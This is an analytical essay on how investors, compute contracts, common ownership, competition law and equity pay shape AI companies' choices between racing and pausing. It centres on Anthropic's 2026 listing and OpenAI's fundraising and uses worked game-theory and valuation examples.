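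Suppliers have also taken on risk. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic (Khaleej Times, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, 2026). If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for too little to repay the lenders, Broadcom has to cover part of their loss, up to about $43 billion. So Broadcom, which sets the terms on which Anthropic gets chips, has its own reason to want Anthropic's revenue to keep rising.

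The cost of a delay depends on what the company delays. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 at least 66% of Anthropic's compute bill went on training, research and internal use, and at most 27% on serving customers. Anthropic says its customers want more than it can supply. If it paused a training run, it could use some of the freed chips to serve those customers and might earn more for a while. The cost would come later, when a rival released a better model. Holding back a finished model costs money sooner, because the company has already paid for the training and customers cannot yet buy the result.

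Investors can also use conditions on their money to change who controls a company. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, a non-profit controlled it and its investors' returns were capped. The new investors reportedly gained the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional structure within two years. In spring 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025.

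Both conditions made it costly for OpenAI to keep its old structure, under which directors had less reason to put investors' returns first, but neither required OpenAI to release anything faster. Such conditions can raise the investors' control weight (w in the earlier example) for every later decision. The investors may not have got everything they wanted, since OpenAI kept its non-profit in formal control and state attorneys general also shaped the outcome.

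### What a delay costs shareholders

Suppose a company's future profits are worth 100 today at a discount rate of 10%. If the whole industry pauses for a year and all the company's profits arrive a year late, the company is worth 100 / 1.1 = 91, so shareholders lose 9%. If the company pauses alone and also permanently loses a fifth of its market, it is worth 80 / 1.1 = 73, so they lose 27%. An investor who might tolerate an industry-wide pause would therefore lose three times as much if the company paused alone.

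These numbers give the payoffs of the two-by-two game. If both companies pause, R = 91, and if the company pauses alone, S = 73. If both race, nothing is delayed and P = 100. If only the rival pauses, T = 120, assuming the company gains the fifth of the market that the rival loses.

If racing carries no danger, investors then prefer even a joint race to joint restraint. But if racing by either company adds a chance x that the shares become worthless, for example through a catastrophe or a ban, then T, P and S are multiplied by 1 − x, while R is unchanged.

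| Added chance of total loss (x) | T | R | P | S | Game for a purely financial investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 91 | 100 | 73 | Deadlock |
| 15% | 102 | 91 | 85 | 62 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | 84 | 91 | 70 | 51 | Assurance game |

Once x exceeds about 9 percentage points, even an investor who cares about nobody else does better if both companies pause than if both race, because the investor then loses more from the danger than from the wait. But until x passes about 24 points, the same investor would still want the company to race while its rival pauses. Even at 30 points, the company would need to be about 73% sure that its rival would pause before pausing was the better choice.

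In the example, the danger is the same whether one company races or two do. If a company racing alone took fewer risks because nobody was chasing it, racing alone would be more attractive than the table shows.

Compute commitments change the result because the payments still fall due on schedule when revenue is delayed. Suppose the company's value of 100 is future revenue worth 300 minus future costs worth 200. The first calculation delayed both by a year. If the company has already committed to paying all the costs on the original dates, a joint delay reduces its value to 300 / 1.1 − 200 = 73.

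| Value after a one-year delay | Everyone delays | Only this company delays |
|---|---|---|
| Costs move with revenue | 91 | 73 |
| All costs already committed | 73 | 18 |

If all of the company's costs are committed, a joint pause hurts shareholders as much as a lone pause did before, and a lone pause nearly wipes them out. They would now prefer the joint pause only if the danger from racing exceeded 27 points, up from 9. A company can therefore make restraint more expensive for its shareholders by signing contracts.

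Real companies fall somewhere between the two rows. Anthropic can cancel some contracts and switch chips from paused training to serving customers, and it would keep selling its existing models during a delay. But a one-year lead might win a rival much more than a fifth of the market.

Investors may also gain from caution. Walter, the entrepreneur quoted in Observer, argues that businesses need AI systems they can trust and that unsafe results can cost them a lot. If customers moved to the safer supplier, a delay for testing might protect the company's market share. He still thinks Anthropic "cannot afford to fall too far behind".

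### Pressure from a market that nobody fools

The valuation example assumes that investors see what the company is doing and judge it correctly. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) showed why managers may still cut corners for a quick gain under such investors, even though doing so might be expected only to lower the share price.

In Stein's model, a company's earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part, but investors see only the total, which they use to forecast future earnings. A manager can secretly raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by spending less on looking after customers. Investors know that managers do this and subtract the amount they expect, so on average nobody is fooled. But if a manager stopped, investors would still subtract that amount from her honest figures, and her company would look weaker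 than it is. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma and describes managers as "trapped".

How far a manager goes depends on two numbers. Let π be the weight she gives to today's share price, for example because she will soon sell some of her shares or because the company must issue new ones. Let α be the weight investors give to this year's earnings when they forecast later ones. With a discount rate r, she keeps borrowing from next year until one more dollar today costs

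(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r)

dollars next year. If r is 10% and she ignores the share price (π = 0), she stops at $1.10, which is the right point for the company. If π is 0.1 and α is 0.5, she stops only at $1.83. She would turn down an investment with an 80% return because it reduced this year's earnings.

Stein's model applies only to sacrifices that outsiders cannot see. Investors can see a new data centre, so a manager gains nothing by trying to neglect it secretly. Investors can hardly see whether a company spent two more weeks testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour. Stein did not write about AI, but his argument suggests that a company under pressure would keep building data centres and save time on testing. If investors assumed that every company did this, a company that tested thoroughly would just look slow to them.

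Stein thought the problem was smaller for start-ups, because their current earnings reveal little about their future. With α at 0.1 in the example above, the manager stops at $1.34. AI companies can still face the problem even though their profits are small or negative, because investors can extrapolate from other things, such as revenue growth or a model's place in the rankings, and managers can inflate those too. Aghion and Stein (2008) study companies that must choose between growth and profit margins while investors shift their emphasis between the two. As long as the market rewards growth, a delay hurts the figure that investors watch most closely.

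Pressure also depends on what Stein calls financial slack, money that lets a company invest without issuing new shares. Anthropic's listing may have eased this pressure. The Irish Times reports that the company has indicated it will probably not need to sell shares again for the foreseeable future, and Amodei said that its stronger finances strengthen "our resolve to do the right thing". In Stein's terms, π should fall. But WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record* notes that the same money also allows the company to expand faster without borrowing more.

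Michael Jensen, Meckling's co-author, argued instead that such pressure disciplines managers who would otherwise waste the owners' money, and his followers tend to see complaints about it as self-serving. A chief executive who blames investors for a hasty release may be hiding her own wish to win. Stein's model doesn't show which view is right about a particular company, and he warns that direct tests are difficult because the most important sacrifices don't appear separately in the company's accounts.

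### What markets did in autumn 2026

Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for slower AI development over a weekend in September 2026. On Monday 14 September, SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, lost 12% to 13% of its market value. Shares in chip makers also fell, as did contracts that let traders bet on the future value of Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which had listed yet.

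Investors may have been punishing restraint, but they may also have been reacting to OpenAI, which had ruled out a 2026 listing that same weekend. Both pieces of news came out while stock exchanges were closed, so Monday's first share prices reflected both. A postponed listing alone would hurt SoftBank, because it would have to wait longer to sell its stake easily. It could also hurt chip makers, whose customers would have less money to spend. The fall in the contracts on Anthropic fits either explanation, because traders may have taken OpenAI's decision as a sign that demand for AI shares was weakening.

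Even if the calls for a slowdown caused part of the fall in chip shares, that fall is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's own shareholders would accept a joint pause. The calls were for the whole industry to slow down, which is the kind of restraint that investors in a single AI company should mind least. An industry-wide pause is worse for chip makers than a pause by one customer, because it leaves them no rival customers to sell to.

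Anthropic's listing two months later is harder to reconcile with the idea that talk of restraint drives investors away. Amodei had not withdrawn his call. The first of the prospectus's 88 risk factors was that the company's models had behaved in unintended and harmful ways. The prospectus also warned that the founders' voting power could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*.

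Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic had first indicated a price of $70 to $78, but it sold 980 million shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook told The National that orders came to about six times the number of shares available, and around half of the institutions that applied received none. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, on a day when the Nasdaq 100 fell just over 2%.

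The company was still valued well below the $2 trillion mentioned in reports in September, a level its shares reached only briefly on the first morning. Investors may have paid less because of the warnings, but worries about AI spending and the departure of Nvidia's chief executive had also unsettled the market.

More importantly, Anthropic was not offering to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own, but that everything else in Amodei's plan must apply to the whole industry. He also thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Ten days after Amodei's call, the company released what it called its best model yet. The investors who bought at $83 showed that they were willing to invest under a chief executive who wants everybody to slow down, as the valuation example predicts. They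 did not have to value a company that paused while its rivals kept going.

OpenAI had a harder time raising money that autumn. On 6 November it closed the first part of a funding round, about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had sought $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Investors cited in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) put the target valuation at $1.5 trillion. The rest of the round was expected to bring the total to as much as $20 billion.

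OpenAI had paused training during those months and postponed its listing, but no investor in these reports says that they gave less because it had slowed down. The reports attribute the smaller round chiefly to a fall in AI shares, doubts about spending on data centres, and fear that the American midterm elections would make data centres harder to build. Prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares were also lowering their valuations in the same weeks. OpenAI's new valuation was still far above the $852 billion of March, though Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026) cautions that the two figures may not be comparable.

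### Paying for a delay in advance

If a delay is expensive mainly because nobody planned for it, a company could plan for one. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026), who works on international AI standards, proposes that a board ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before it approves a launch. The model would cover which computing bills would continue, what the company has promised its customers, and what would happen to its cash, its forecasts to investors and its staff's pay. Sharma chose 90 days as a stress test, not as a recommended length. He argues that a board has "already tilted the decision" if it budgets for acceleration but has no money for restraint.

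Anthropic's published figures are enough for a crude version of the test. Over 90 days, its commitments for the year to September 2027 come to about $17 billion and its other running costs to nearly $8 billion. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, the company would be about $8 billion short. If revenue halved, it would be short by about $16.5 billion, or 7% of the cash it had after the listing, so it passes easily on cash alone.

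The effect on the company's value is larger. At a 10% discount rate, delaying all profits by 90 days lowers that value by about 2.3%, or $30 billion at the first day's closing price. A cash reserve can cover the company's bills, but it can't replace customers who leave for a rival. If the company paused alone and permanently lost one-twentieth of its market, the loss would rise to about $92 billion.

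A budget made in advance could still change how investors react. When a company unexpectedly holds back a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether the cause is a safety problem or a technical failure, and a company with a technical failure has a strong incentive to call the delay caution. If the company had said beforehand what would trigger a delay and had left room for one in its forecasts, investors would have less reason to assume a technical failure. In the earlier example, a penalty of two points for restraint raised the trust threshold from 33% to 67%. Halving the penalty to one point would lower the threshold to 50%.

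Outsiders can't fully calculate what slowing down would cost Anthropic, because the revenue targets tied to Google's investment are secret. Anthropic's board can do that calculation, and it could negotiate terms under which a delay for safety doesn't count as a missed target.

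## Investors who own shares in several rival companies

When one AI company takes customers from a rival, an investor who owns shares only in the first company gains. If she owns the same fraction of both, her loss on one cancels her gain on the other, and she also bears part of what both spend competing. Economists call owning shares in competing companies common ownership. Many investors in Anthropic also own part of OpenAI or another developer, so common ownership could offset some of the pressure to race.

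### How a shared owner changes the game

Suppose a company maximises its own profit plus λ times its rival's profit. (In Hart and Zingales's model, λ was instead the weight on harm to other people.) An investor who owns 10% of the company and 5% of the rival gains half as much from a dollar of the rival's profit as from a dollar of the company's, so she would choose λ = 0.5.

With the investors' payoffs from the earlier example (R = 8, T = 12, P = 4, S = 0), the company now compares these totals:

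| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains** | 8 + 8λ | 0 + 12λ |
| **Company races** | 12 + 0λ | 4 + 4λ |

Whatever the rival does, racing raises the company's own payoff by 4 and lowers the rival's by 8. Restraint is therefore the better move when 8λ exceeds 4, which means λ is above 0.5, and the prisoner's dilemma disappears. Below 0.5 the company still races, so a small overlap in ownership does not change its choice in this game.

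The result also depends on how much a company gains by racing alone. If T were 20 instead of 12, an owner of equal stakes would get 16 in total if both companies held back and 20 if only one raced, so she would want a single winner. An investor who expects almost all the value to go to whichever company builds AGI first may think this way, and owning several developers would not make her favour a pause.

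### What happened to air fares

The best-known evidence comes from US airlines, whose shares belong largely to the same few asset managers. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) starts with the standard measure of market concentration, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. Ten equal companies score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. US merger guidelines at the time presumed that a merger in a concentrated market would increase market power if it added more than 200 points. Adjusting the measure for shared owners added ten times that amount.

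The study then followed individual routes over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between routes, such as distance. Fares rose on routes where common ownership rose. Investors might have been buying airlines that were about to raise their prices anyway, so another test used only the changes in common ownership that came from the merger of two asset managers, BlackRock and Barclays Global Investors. That merger combined their airline holdings for reasons that had little to do with fares on particular routes. The correlation remained in this test.

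After re-examining the evidence, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) argued in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* that the correlation between common ownership and fares came from the airlines' market shares, not from ownership. The measure of common ownership includes market shares, which can move with fares for many other reasons. Schmalz and Tecu replied that the "placebo" tests do not justify this claim.

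*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* found that fares rose when airlines had more owners in common, but fell when those owners also held more shares in other industries. A likely reason is that an investor who also owns hotels, or companies whose staff travel, loses on those holdings when flights are expensive. Stakes held by the three largest index-fund managers were associated with lower fares, and stakes held by other common owners with higher ones.

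If AI companies are similar to airlines, a technology fund that owns several developers has more reason to want a slower race than an index fund that owns the whole economy, including thousands of businesses that want better AI soon. But the index fund would lose more in a catastrophe, a risk with no counterpart in the airline studies. Economists still disagree about whether common ownership affects air fares, which are much easier to measure than the care a company takes before releasing a model.

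### From a shareholder's interest to a manager's decision

Even if diversified shareholders would gain from less competition, their interests still have to affect how the manager runs the company. Shareholders can elect directors who favour caution, argue for it in meetings, or approve pay that depends less on beating rivals. They can also just not push the manager to compete harder. A manager who would rather avoid a price war may never start one if no shareholder demands it, so nobody has to give an improper instruction.

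Diversified investors' silence probably does less to limit competition in AI than in other industries, because founders who want to build AGI don't need investors to push them. The investors would have to hold the founders back, most effectively by withholding money. But a fund that refuses to finance a race bears the whole cost of refusing while all the other owners share the benefit, and another fund can usually take its place.

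Newcomer's *Latest Fundraising Efforts Show OpenAI & Anthropic on Divergent Paths* describes how investors who own shares in both companies compared them in November 2026 while deciding whether to put in more money. This does not look like an effort to calm the rivalry. One of these investors spoke of "infinite demand" for Anthropic's shares among long-term investors. An investor with existing stakes in both companies may want them to compete less, but she will put new money into the one she expects to do better. Each company therefore has a reason to look like the leader, even to investors who own shares in both.

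### Who owns stakes in more than one developer

Venture capital firms used to avoid backing direct competitors, but by February 2026 many were doing so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI And Anthropic Vying For Funding, But Whose Side Are Investors On?* cites a *Wired* analysis that found roughly 90 investors had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. They made up almost 42% of OpenAI's investors and nearly a third of Anthropic's. These figures don't measure how much of either company the shared investors own. Some firms still back only one of the two. Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures have invested in OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst in Anthropic.

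The largest outside stakes in Anthropic belong to technology companies. Amazon owns 14.7% and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Their shares carry no votes. Amazon's stake would be 23.8% if it converted all its notes into shares. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

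The table lists some investors with interests in more than one developer. It also draws on KSL's *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters summary.

| Investor | Interests in AI developers | Business with developers |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | All of Google DeepMind; 13.7% of Anthropic | Cloud computing, chips |
| Amazon | Its own models; 14.7% of Anthropic; had discussed investing in OpenAI by February 2026 | Cloud computing, chips |
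| Microsoft | Its own models; OpenAI; Anthropic | Cloud computing |
| Nvidia | Anthropic; had discussed investing in OpenAI by February 2026 | Chips |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI; xAI; in talks with Anthropic in February 2026 | Partner in OpenAI's Stargate data centres |
| Sequoia, ICONIQ | OpenAI; Anthropic | None reported |
| D1 Capital | Anthropic; SpaceX, which owns xAI | None reported |

None of the purely financial investors seems to own much of Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the prospectus discloses only two significant shareholders, Amazon and Alphabet, and doesn't name investors with less than 5% unless they are selling.

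Index funds are about to join them. Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, which would be in December, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are already listed. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, but anyone who owns Microsoft shares already has an indirect stake in it. A fund that owns about the same fraction of every listed company has a λ close to 1. But its managers earn a small fee on the fund's value, so they have little reason to spend money influencing any one company.

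### Owners that are also rivals or suppliers

Google owns all of its own AI business and 13.7% of Anthropic. When it gains a dollar of profit at Anthropic's expense, it loses less than 14 cents through its stake. Its λ is therefore 0.137, far below the 0.5 needed in the example, so the stake would hardly slow Google down.

If Google could make Anthropic's decisions, it would want Anthropic to restrain itself while Google kept racing. In the example, Google gets 12 if only Anthropic restrains and about 9.1 if both do. Anthropic therefore has reason to deny votes to an owner like Google. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also warns that cloud providers could favour their own models in pricing or in access to computing power. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calls the technology companies' stakes "clear hedges" on their own AI work.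 A hedge protects Google if Anthropic wins, but gives it little reason to prefer a slower race.

A supplier that owns shares in rival AI companies may even want them to race faster. Imagine a chip maker that owns 2% of each of two AI companies. If the two companies race, each loses $100 billion in value, so the chip maker loses $4 billion on its shares. But if each company also buys $20 billion more of its chips, and half of that is profit, the chip maker earns $20 billion, for a net gain of $16 billion.

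Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The agreements required the AI companies to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff called this "circular spending" and suggested it may reduce what the investor stands to lose. Amazon has since invested more in Anthropic, and KSL reports that Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon would receive that money even if its Anthropic shares lost value, provided Anthropic could still pay.

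### What competition law allows

Investors who want rivals to slow down together face much the same legal problem as the companies. A shared investor that carries promises between two companies may itself become part of an unlawful agreement. American law also bars share purchases that may substantially lessen competition. It exempts people who hold shares solely as an investment, but they can lose the exemption if they use their shares to reduce competition.

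In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal producers to press for lower output. The firms denied it, and in August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The asset managers were supposedly trying to limit climate change, a wider harm like the catastrophe that some AI investors fear. Good intentions may not be a defence, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

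A shareholder can still ask one company to test its models for longer, and vote for directors who agree. The legal risk rises if she makes her request conditional on a rival doing the same, though a conditional request would help most in an assurance game.

Shared investors might also make each company more confident that the other will hold back, because they can see what both are doing. The FTC staff found that cloud partners could get information about AI models, development methods, finances and customer use that others could not. An investor who knew that both companies had paused could reassure each of them. But the same access would also help an investor pass one company's secrets to the other. Michael Torosian, a lawyer at Baker Botts, told the Los Angeles Times, "The real risk is information leakage." An outside auditor with no stake in either company could probably offer the same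 reassurance more safely.

The FTC report did not decide whether any of the partnerships was illegal. Its main concern was that they might restrict competition by limiting rivals' access to computing power and engineers or by making it harder for AI companies to change suppliers. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, partly dissented in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). In August 2025, the law firm Troutman wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance under the Trump administration was uncertain.

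### How strong the effect could be

Common ownership alone is unlikely to make restraint the better move regardless of what the rival does. If some owners have equal stakes in both companies and the rest own only one, the owners with stakes in both need more than half of the influence to push λ above 0.5. At Anthropic they can't get a majority of the votes on most matters, because the founders hold 50.1% of the voting power on those matters.

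A smaller λ could still matter in a company whose leaders already favour restraint. In the earlier example, investors with a control weight of 0.4 raised the leaders' trust threshold from 33% to 78%. If a quarter of those investors' influence belongs to people with equal stakes in the rival, the investors' average λ is 0.25. That raises R − T from 0.8 to 1.6 and lowers P − S from 2.8 to 2, so the trust threshold drops to 56%. A chief executive who thought her rival was 60% likely to hold back could then hold back too.

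That calculation assumes that shared owners use their influence to protect both investments. But the investors who compared OpenAI and Anthropic in November were deciding which one to give more money, and suppliers such as Nvidia profit from selling to both. Common ownership might therefore lead a company to hold back if it was already close to doing so, but there is little sign so far that it has slowed the race.

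## Pay tied to valuation and growth

Shareholders can't watch every decision, so they pay the people who make them partly in shares. A chief executive who owns shares loses money when the other shareholders do, which gives her a reason not to waste theirs. In an AI company, the same arrangement means that leaders and staff share personally in whatever the company gains by racing.

Such pay can change a company's choice without giving investors more votes. Suppose the chief executive in the earlier example has full control, but her shares lead her to give investors' payoffs a quarter of the weight in her decisions. Her trust threshold rises from 33% to 56%. If investors also have a quarter of the control, their payoffs get about 44% of the total weight, and the threshold reaches 85%.

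### Rewarding what the company can measure

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) how to pay someone whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils for the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

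In the model, an employee divides her effort among several tasks, and effort is a burden to her. The employer sees only imperfect measures of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus based on each measure. The employee dislikes risk, so a bonus that depends partly on luck is an expensive way to pay her. She earns no bonus for a task the employer can't measure at all, so she does only as much of it as she wants to.

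A simplified version leaves out luck. Suppose a researcher can work on a model's benchmark scores or look for dangerous behaviour. Let t₁ be her effort on the scores and t₂ her effort on safety. The company pays a bonus b for each unit of t₁. She cares about safety, so a unit of t₂ is worth 6 to her without any pay. Her effort costs her

½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁t₂,

where k measures how far the tasks compete. When k is positive, work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. With k = 0.5 she chooses as follows:

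| Bonus for benchmark work (b) | Benchmark work (t₁) | Safety work (t₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 |

She cares about safety equally in the first and last rows, but by the last row the bonus has made acting on that concern too costly for her.

The best bonus therefore depends on the value of the unmeasured work. If a unit of benchmark work is worth V₁ to the company and a unit of safety work is worth V₂, the company should set the bonus at b = V₁ − kV₂. With V₁ at 9, the bonus should be 9 if V₂ is 0, 6 if V₂ is 6, and zero if V₂ is 12 or more. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be best even when one of the tasks is easy to measure.

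This holds only if the tasks compete for effort. When k is zero, the researcher does 6 units of safety work whatever the bonus, and when k is negative, a bonus for benchmark results makes her do more of both benchmark and safety work. Anthropic suggests in its prospectus that its own work fits the negative case, describing a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That is plausible for some research, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both more useful and easier to control. It is least plausible just before a release, when two more weeks of testing would delay customers' access to the model by two weeks.

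Shares reward an employee much less directly than a bonus does. An employee with $10 million of Anthropic's shares would lose about $8,000 if she caused a delay that cost shareholders $1 billion, so she has little financial reason to rush her own tests. But the 90-day pause that might cost shareholders $92 billion would cost her about $720,000. Bonuses and promotions are therefore more likely to distort daily work, while shares affect what staff want the whole company to do.

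### When people can sell

Executives usually receive shares that vest in instalments over several years. An executive about to sell wants a high share price now, even if that means a lower one later. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) tests whether this affects investment, using about 2,000 listed American companies between 2006 and 2010. Boards had set the vesting dates years in advance, so they were unlikely to reflect a company's current opportunities. When more of a chief executive's equity was about to vest, the company's spending on research and on buildings and equipment grew more slowly.

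A later study, *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022), found that companies also bought back more shares and made more acquisitions when their chief executive's equity was vesting, and that shareholders did worse in the following years. This makes it less likely that removing waste is the general explanation for those cuts.

Vesting also affects publicity. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans and colleagues, 2018) found that companies put out 20% more optional news in months when the chief executive's shares vested. The extra news was positive and lifted the share price only briefly. AI companies have a lot of freedom over when to announce a model, so this finding may apply to them more easily than the one about research spending.

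For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to avoid missing an earnings target. About 55% would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value, and 78% would give up some value for smoother earnings, though most of them only a little. These answers are self-reported, but executives have no obvious reason to exaggerate this behaviour. They cared more about their reputation and the share price than about their bonuses, so reforming bonuses alone would leave most of the pressure to meet earnings targets in place.

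Unlike the companies in these studies, frontier AI companies have investors who want them to spend heavily on research, so cutting that spending would hardly raise the share price. An AI executive with shares to sell would gain more by shortening safety testing, as Stein's argument suggests, or by bringing forward a release. No comparable study of AI companies exists, and one would be hard to do because there are so few of them.

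The share price matters to Anthropic's staff on certain dates. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most will have to fix the number, price and date of each sale at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days for many of them. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that insiders and earlier investors may sell up to 1.7 billion shares just after the annual results for 2026. Up to 3 billion more become available after the next quarter's results or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first.

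The rules about fixing sales in advance make it harder to trade on inside information, but sellers can still hope for a high price on the chosen date. The chief executives in the vesting studies also knew their vesting dates long beforehand. A decision to delay a model in spring 2027 would therefore come when many of the people affected were waiting to sell.

The founders have less reason to think about next quarter. Each sold only about 1.4% of their shares in the offering, and The Tech Portal reports that they may have to hold the rest for up to a year. OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, so its staff depend on share sales the company arranges.

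### Paying managers to be aggressive

Owners sometimes gain by hiring a manager who wants something other than profit. John Vickers showed this in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985). In 1987, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Steven Sklivas, in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, worked out pay contracts that give managers such goals. Their idea, strategic delegation, is that an owner chooses or pays a manager partly for the effect on rivals.

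Suppose two companies make the same product and each decides how much to produce. The price starts at $30 above the cost of making a unit and falls by $1 for every unit that either company produces. Each company's most profitable output is half the difference between 30 and its rival's output. If both managers seek profit, each company produces 10 units, earns $10 on each and makes a profit of $100.

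Now one owner pays its manager to act as if each unit cost $6 less than it does. The true unit cost is $20, so the owner could base the bonus 70% on profit and 30% on revenue, which makes the manager count only $14 of each unit's cost. The manager then produces half the difference between 36 and the rival's output. The rival sees the contract, expects more output and cuts its own. The first company produces 14 units and the rival produces 8. Both earn $8 per unit, so their profits are $112 and $64. If both owners use this contract, each company produces 12 units, earns $6 per unit and makes $72.

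| Profit of the company that chooses the row | Rival's manager seeks profit | Rival's manager is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Own manager seeks profit** | 100 | 64 |
| **Own manager is aggressive** | 112 | 72 |

The owners therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when they write the contracts. Someone who watched only the managers would see two people who love growth, and might not guess that the owners wanted them to pursue it for the sake of profit.

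The result reverses if the companies sell slightly different products and compete on price. Suppose each sells 120 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own markup over cost, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's markup. With profit-seeking managers, both charge a markup of $40 and earn $3,200. If one owner pays its manager to act as if each unit cost $7.50 more, that manager raises the markup to $44 and the rival raises its own to $41. The first company then earns $3,212 and the rival $3,362. If both owners pay their managers this way, each company earns $3,375. Each owner therefore gains from this pay scheme whatever the other does, and both earn more when both use it, while their customers pay higher prices.

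The two cases differ in how the rival responds. A company produces less if it expects its rival to produce more, but cuts its prices if it expects its rival to cut prices. The speed of AI development looks more like price, at least in the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, where rivals respond to a slowdown by slowing down somewhat too. An owner in such a race may gain by appointing a chief executive a little more cautious than herself, if rivals know that the executive is more cautious.

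Buying computing power looks more like choosing a quantity. A company that has ordered enormous data centres may persuade rivals that too few customers will remain to justify building their own. A rival that is far behind might also give up when the leader speeds up. Owners could therefore want a manager who builds aggressively and releases carefully, though the computing bills would later make careful releases more expensive.

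All of this depends on rivals seeing the contract. If one owner in the quantity example secretly hired an aggressive manager, the rival would keep producing 10 units. The manager would produce 13, the margin would fall to $7, and the owner would earn $91 instead of $100. Likewise, a secret reward for restraint can't slow down a rival who doesn't know about it.

As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish its top executives' pay every year. OpenAI, which is still private, does not. Neither has to reveal what it rewards a research manager for, and boards can change contracts between reports. A simpler explanation for why AI companies pay in shares is that they are competing for scarce staff, as Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. The shares can encourage racing even if nobody chose them for their effect on rivals.

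### What leaders and staff own

Anthropic's seven founders each kept between 237 million and 241 million shares after the listing, according to Financial Express. At the offer price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion. Each founder has roughly 3.2% of the company's Class A stock but a smaller share of the whole company. The seven together own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times.

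A year's pay matters little compared with such holdings. The Straits Times reports that Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and option awards. A 1% change in the share price from $83 changes the value of his holding by about $197 million, or 11 times his pay for that year.

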